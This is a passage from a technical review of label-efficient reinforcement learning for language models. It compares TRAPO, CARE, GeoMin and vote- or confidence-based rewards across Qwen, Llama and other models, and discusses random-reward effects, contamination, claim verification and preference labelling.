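| Distilled 1.5B, mathematics | 38.8 | 42.8 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Distilled 1.5B, general | 4.9 | 19.2 | 22.6 | 32.1 |

On Llama, full labelling beat voting by only 0.7 points in mathematics, so TRAPO had only a small gap to close. TRAPO's half-point lead over full labelling is about the size of the variation between repeated runs. On the general benchmarks, every trained Llama model scored below the untrained one, including the model trained with full labels. Most of the loss came from the multiple-choice test ARC-c, where scores fell from 24.2 to between 10 and 14. Those scores are well below guessing, which again suggests that the answers were unreadable.

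These scores come from the best checkpoints, so they don't show the early collapse of label-free training on Llama. A team that kept training would gain more from TRAPO than the 1.2 points in the table.

On the distilled model, TRAPO recovered 56% of the difference between voting and full labelling in mathematics, but only 26% on the general benchmarks. The paper's text gives TRAPO's gains over voting as 2.0 and 9.5 points, but according to the table, those are the amounts by which it fell short of full labelling, and the gains were 2.5 and 3.4 points.

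Zhu and colleagues, however, found that TRAPO scored 1.7 points below plain mixing on the same 1.5B model. They labelled 10% of a pool of hard mathematics problems, so the two experiments differ in several ways, but TRAPO's advantage on this model clearly depends on the setup.

On the distilled Llama-8B, GeoMin also led the next best method by 9.6 points on the general benchmarks, but all of that lead came from ARC-c, where it scored 65.1 against 34.8 for plain mixing with votes. It was slightly behind on GPQA. Zhu and colleagues did not train either distilled model with all the labels, so GeoMin can be compared with full supervision only on Qwen3-8B.

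CARE has the best results outside the Qwen family, on Phi-4-mini. However, ordinary GRPO also tended to collapse on this model when Wang and colleagues left out the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so verified labels do not protect against every kind of instability.

Results on models of up to 8 billion parameters are weak evidence about much larger ones. A stronger model should cast fewer wrong votes on the same problems, leaving fewer errors for labels to correct. But a team would probably train it on harder problems, where its votes might be no better. Yang and colleagues expect larger models to benefit even more from unlabelled data, but they have not tested this.

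### Why gains on Qwen need care

Some Qwen models improve in mathematics even when the reward is random. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

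One of three competing explanations involves clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far a single update can change a token's probability. Random rewards favour no answer on average, but clipping can bias the updates towards what the model already tends to do. One such tendency in Qwen2.5-Math is reasoning in the style of computer code, which may help it solve problems.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems (contamination). Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that the Qwen2.5-Math technical report acknowledges possible contamination from the MATH dataset.

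The third explanation is that strong models from any family can improve under random rewards. As evidence, some researchers calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter and report gains on models other than Qwen.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that the prompt matters too. It describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on sequences of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

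This matters for TRAPO because its main experiments use Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Much of that model's rise from 19.0 to 42.6 may not depend on correct rewards. Comparisons between two trained versions of the model are safer, since both can benefit from the same effect. Results on the 2025 AIME alone offer a further check, because the contest took place after the model's release.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of all mathematics tests | AIME 2025 |
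|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 4.9 |
| Votes on 45,000 problems | 38.2 | 12.7 |
| 1,000 labels alone | 39.4 | 13.5 |
| 1,000 labels, 3,000 problems with votes | 39.2 | 10.7 |
| 1,000 labels, 3,000 unlabelled, TRAPO | 42.6 | 13.8 |
| 4,000 labels, 12,000 unlabelled, TRAPO | 45.6 | 17.1 |
| 45,000 labels | 45.5 | 15.3 |

With 1,000 labels, TRAPO's lead over the labels-only run shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.3. With 4,000, it still beats full labelling. Both results are uncertain because the newer test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. The test supports TRAPO's results much more weakly than the average does.

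### Which models learn from weak rewards?

Rahman and colleagues studied why the same training works on one model and fails on another. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles under three kinds of weak supervision: very few labelled problems, many wrong labels, and no labels. For each model, they kept only problems that it solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts.

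In the first experiment, the researchers trained on as few as eight labelled problems. They measured how long the reward took to reach 99% of its maximum, which they define as saturation, and how much the model had improved by then.

| Model | Subject of the eight problems | Steps to saturation | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 302 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | 268 | 25.3 |
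| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 170 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | 161 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | 55 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Science | 61 | 7.3 |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that a long rise in reward is a sign that the model is learning something general, and fast saturation a sign that it is memorising. Training the Qwen models on 2,048 problems was hardly better than training them on eight, but Llama needed at least 512 problems to generalise well.

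Much of the Qwen models' improvement in the table probably comes from skills they already had, which almost any training would bring out. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved as much on mathematics from eight science problems as from eight mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.0 points on MATH-500 from eight graph puzzles, almost the same as its gain from random rewards. A small label budget will therefore look more effective on these models than on one that has to learn the subject.

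In the second experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer, so the errors resembled wrong votes. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most models did about as well as with correct labels. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science when 70% were wrong, but Llama got worse in those subjects when 50% or more were wrong, as did Qwen on graph puzzles. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast at every error rate, so it evidently learned wrong answers as easily as right ones. The wrong labels stayed fixed during training, whereas votes can become less accurate as the model changes, so training that works with 70% wrong labels may fail with 70% wrong votes.

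In the third experiment, which used 1,024 unlabelled problems for training, voting improved only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics. The others failed, some after a temporary gain. But in Fang and colleagues' experiments, voting on fairly easy problems did improve Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A model's family is therefore not enough to predict whether voting will work, and the difficulty of the problems may matter as much.

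Rahman and colleagues looked for a property that would explain the failures. Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration was not the cause. They then had another language model judge whether the reasoning in each response supported its final answer. In mathematics, Llama often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not justify them. A reward for the final answer reinforces these responses as strongly as ones with sound reasoning.

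To test whether better reasoning would help, the researchers prepared several versions of Llama-3.2-3B before reinforcement learning. They first trained some versions on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then trained every version on 43,500 problems with either full reasoning or only the final solution to imitate. The versions trained on full reasoning improved substantially during reinforcement learning with eight labels or with votes alone, and improved most if they had also been trained on the mathematical text. When 70% of the labels were wrong, full reasoning helped only in combination with that text. The standard Instruct model did not improve in any of these settings.

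This is good evidence that preparation matters more than the choice of weak reward. But the preparation itself uses many labels, which weakens it as a way to save them. Rahman and colleagues kept only reasoning that led to a correct answer, which required 43,500 verified answers. Such data are public in mathematics but could be prohibitively difficult to obtain in a specialised field. The result also suggests why GeoMin's success on the distilled Llama may not carry over to an ordinary Llama, since distillation had already taught the distilled model to reason at length.

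### Labels in one subject, unlabelled problems in another

A team often has answers in one subject and wants a model to improve in others. Yang and colleagues tested this case on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 1,000 labelled mathematics problems and 1,000 unlabelled problems from other subjects. The table shows each label-free score, then the score with the mathematics labels.

| Reward on unlabelled problems | Mathematics | General benchmarks |
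|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.3 → 35.2 | 48.9 → 45.8 |
| Self-certainty | 39.2 → 38.6 | 53.4 → 51.9 |
| Token entropy | 36.7 → 38.6 | 48.9 → 50.7 |
| Sentence entropy | 37.4 → 37.8 | 50.9 → 50.2 |
| Votes filtered by TRAPO | 41.0 | 56.9 |
| All 2,000 problems labelled | 41.9 | 57.8 |

With plain mixing, mathematics labels did not reliably help in other subjects. Three of the four mixes did worse on the general benchmarks than the same reward without labels. All four also did worse than training on the 1,000 mathematics labels alone, which scored 39.4 in mathematics and 52.1 on the general benchmarks in the main experiment.

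TRAPO improved on that labels-only result by 1.6 points in mathematics and 4.8 on the general benchmarks, and came within a point of full labelling on both. This is surprisingly good for a filter that compares progress in other subjects with average progress in mathematics.

It is less clear that the model learned the other subjects from the unlabelled problems. In the main experiment, TRAPO reached 56.1 on the general benchmarks with 3,000 unlabelled mathematics problems, almost the same score as with 1,000 problems from other subjects. Better general reasoning or more readable answers could explain both scores. Testing the model on facts or methods specific to the unlabelled subjects would help show whether it learned them.

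### Logic puzzles and code

Logic puzzles provide the clearest evidence that labels can add something a Qwen model does not already have. On Wang and colleagues' puzzles, full labelling improved Qwen3-8B greatly, while voting did not help at all. The next table shows the results of different ways of choosing which labels to use with a 20% budget.

| How the labels were chosen | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini |
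|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.4 | 29.6 | 10.5 | 22.9 |
| Highest entropy of the answers | 4.1 | 12.8 | 29.8 | 26.3 |
| Largest true gap | 14.7 | 71.4 | 82.9 | 34.3 |
| CARE | 21.0 | 85.3 | 91.0 | 40.0 |
| All problems labelled | 20.9 | 90.2 | 92.7 | 41.3 |

CARE recovered at least 92% of the difference between voting and full labelling on every model, a larger share than on any Qwen3 model in mathematics. Using entropy to choose which examples to label worked much better than choosing at random on the 8B model but much worse on the 4B model, so a selection rule that works on one model can fail on another in the same family.

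The training puzzles had three to seven islanders, and some test puzzles had eight. On the puzzles with eight, Qwen3-8B scored 77.4 with CARE and 84.6 with full labelling. The difference is 7.2 points, compared with 1.8 over all the puzzles, so the missing labels may matter more when a model has to generalize beyond its training problems.

Programs can solve such puzzles, so the labels that help most here are also among the easiest to obtain. The same is partly true of code, where a verified label is usually a set of tests that a program must pass. Good tests can take a lot of work to write, but they can then check any number of attempts.

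Voting is hard to apply to code because two correct programs may look different. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested four rewards based on the model's confidence. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems and measured its accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent coding problems. Rewarding low token entropy raised accuracy to 16.6% by step 30, above the 15.4% that training with real tests reached at step 100. But none of the four rewards kept improving the model, and one of them, self-certainty, had reduced accuracy to 9.3% by step 200.

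The model's responses also shortened, from an average of about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, depending on the reward. Training with real tests kept them at about 5,300. All four rewards average over the length of the response, so shortening it does not automatically raise the reward. In He and colleagues' mathematics experiments, by contrast, entropy rewards led to long, repetitive text. A safeguard designed for one subject, such as a length limit, could therefore miss the failure in another.

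Jin and colleagues also tried switching from self-certainty to real tests partway through training, which gave no significant improvement over using real tests from the start. The result fits the case for using labels first, but it comes from one small model trained for only 40 steps after each switch. They did not mix the two kinds of reward, so it remains unknown whether a few problems with tests could anchor training on many without them.

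### Verdicts that people dispute

Claim verification is closer to human judgement, because people must decide whether a document supports a claim. *DecomposeRL* trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to break a claim into questions, answer them from the document, and return a verdict of "supported" or "refuted". Its training set has 5,464 claims, so about 546 have labels at a supervision rate of 10%. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and refuted claims. The first column covers nine datasets of the kinds used in training, and the second covers two others.

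| Training | Nine familiar datasets | Two unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None, verdict only | 83.7 | 63.7 |
| None, with step-by-step reasoning | 83.3 | 68.5 |
| 10% of claims labelled | 84.6 | 69.7 |
| All claims labelled | 86.3 | 69.8 |

The model trained with 10% of the labels scores 1.7 points below the fully labelled one on the familiar datasets and matches it on the others. However, the untrained model was already close. On the familiar datasets, training with all the labels gained 2.6 points over the untrained model with its better prompt, and training with 10% gained 0.9, about a third as much. The smallest share of labels tested was 10%, so it is unclear how much of the gain needed any labels.

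The labelled share also understates how much outside information the training used. DecomposeRL selected its 5,464 claims by keeping those for which an existing fact-checking model gave the correct verdict a probability of 30% to 80%, and by balancing supported and refuted claims. Both steps require labels for claims that later count as unlabelled. During training, a separate and larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged the quality of the questions and answers. A team starting with 546 labels and no such judge could not reproduce this setup.

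Limiting verdicts to two options also hides some disagreement. Careful readers may reach different verdicts when a claim is partly true or the document doesn't settle it. The model can answer "I don't know" to an individual question, but its final verdict must be one of the two. Training then treats a debatable verdict as correct and rewards the model for agreeing with it.

### Preferences

A preference is a judgement that one response is better than another, so it doesn't score responses the model produces later. Suppose a team trains on 500 prompts for eight epochs with eight rollouts per prompt, which produces 32,000 responses. The team could score all of them using reference answers to the 500 prompts. Without reference answers, people would have to assess each new response. In practice, they can judge only a small sample, so something else has to score the rest.

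*Spread Preference Annotation*, by Kim and colleagues, starts with a small set of human preferences. The model then generates new pairs of responses, labels them with its own preferences, and trains on the result. Because the model labels its own training data, the human labels are needed both to train it to judge and to correct its responses.

Errors in such judgements could do more harm than wrong votes in mathematics. If a model prefers longer responses, for example, that preference affects every prompt and pushes the parameters in the same direction, much as the shared rule about length did in Wilson and colleagues' experiment.

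Disagreement between people also makes a model's own judgements harder to check. Suppose the model's choices match those of one human judge on 70% of pairs. People may all agree on every pair, with the model wrong on 30% of them. Or the model may always choose the more popular response, while 30% of people prefer the other one. These cases look the same with one human judgement per pair. With two, they can be told apart, because two people would always agree in the first case but only $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$ of the time in the second. It is therefore worth spending part of the budget on second judgements.

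One judgement per pair can still be enough to measure drift. If a team picks both the pairs and the people at random, individual disagreement adds noise to the average but no bias. The correction for the model's average error then works as it does for mathematics problems, but needs more labels for the same precision.

Collecting more labels does not settle whose preferences should count. If 60% of people prefer brief medical advice and 40% prefer detailed advice, a random sample will favour brief answers however large it is. A sample of doctors or of patients might favour something else. In mathematics, a larger label budget brings the reward closer to a correct answer, but for preferences it only gives a more precise estimate of what the chosen group prefers.
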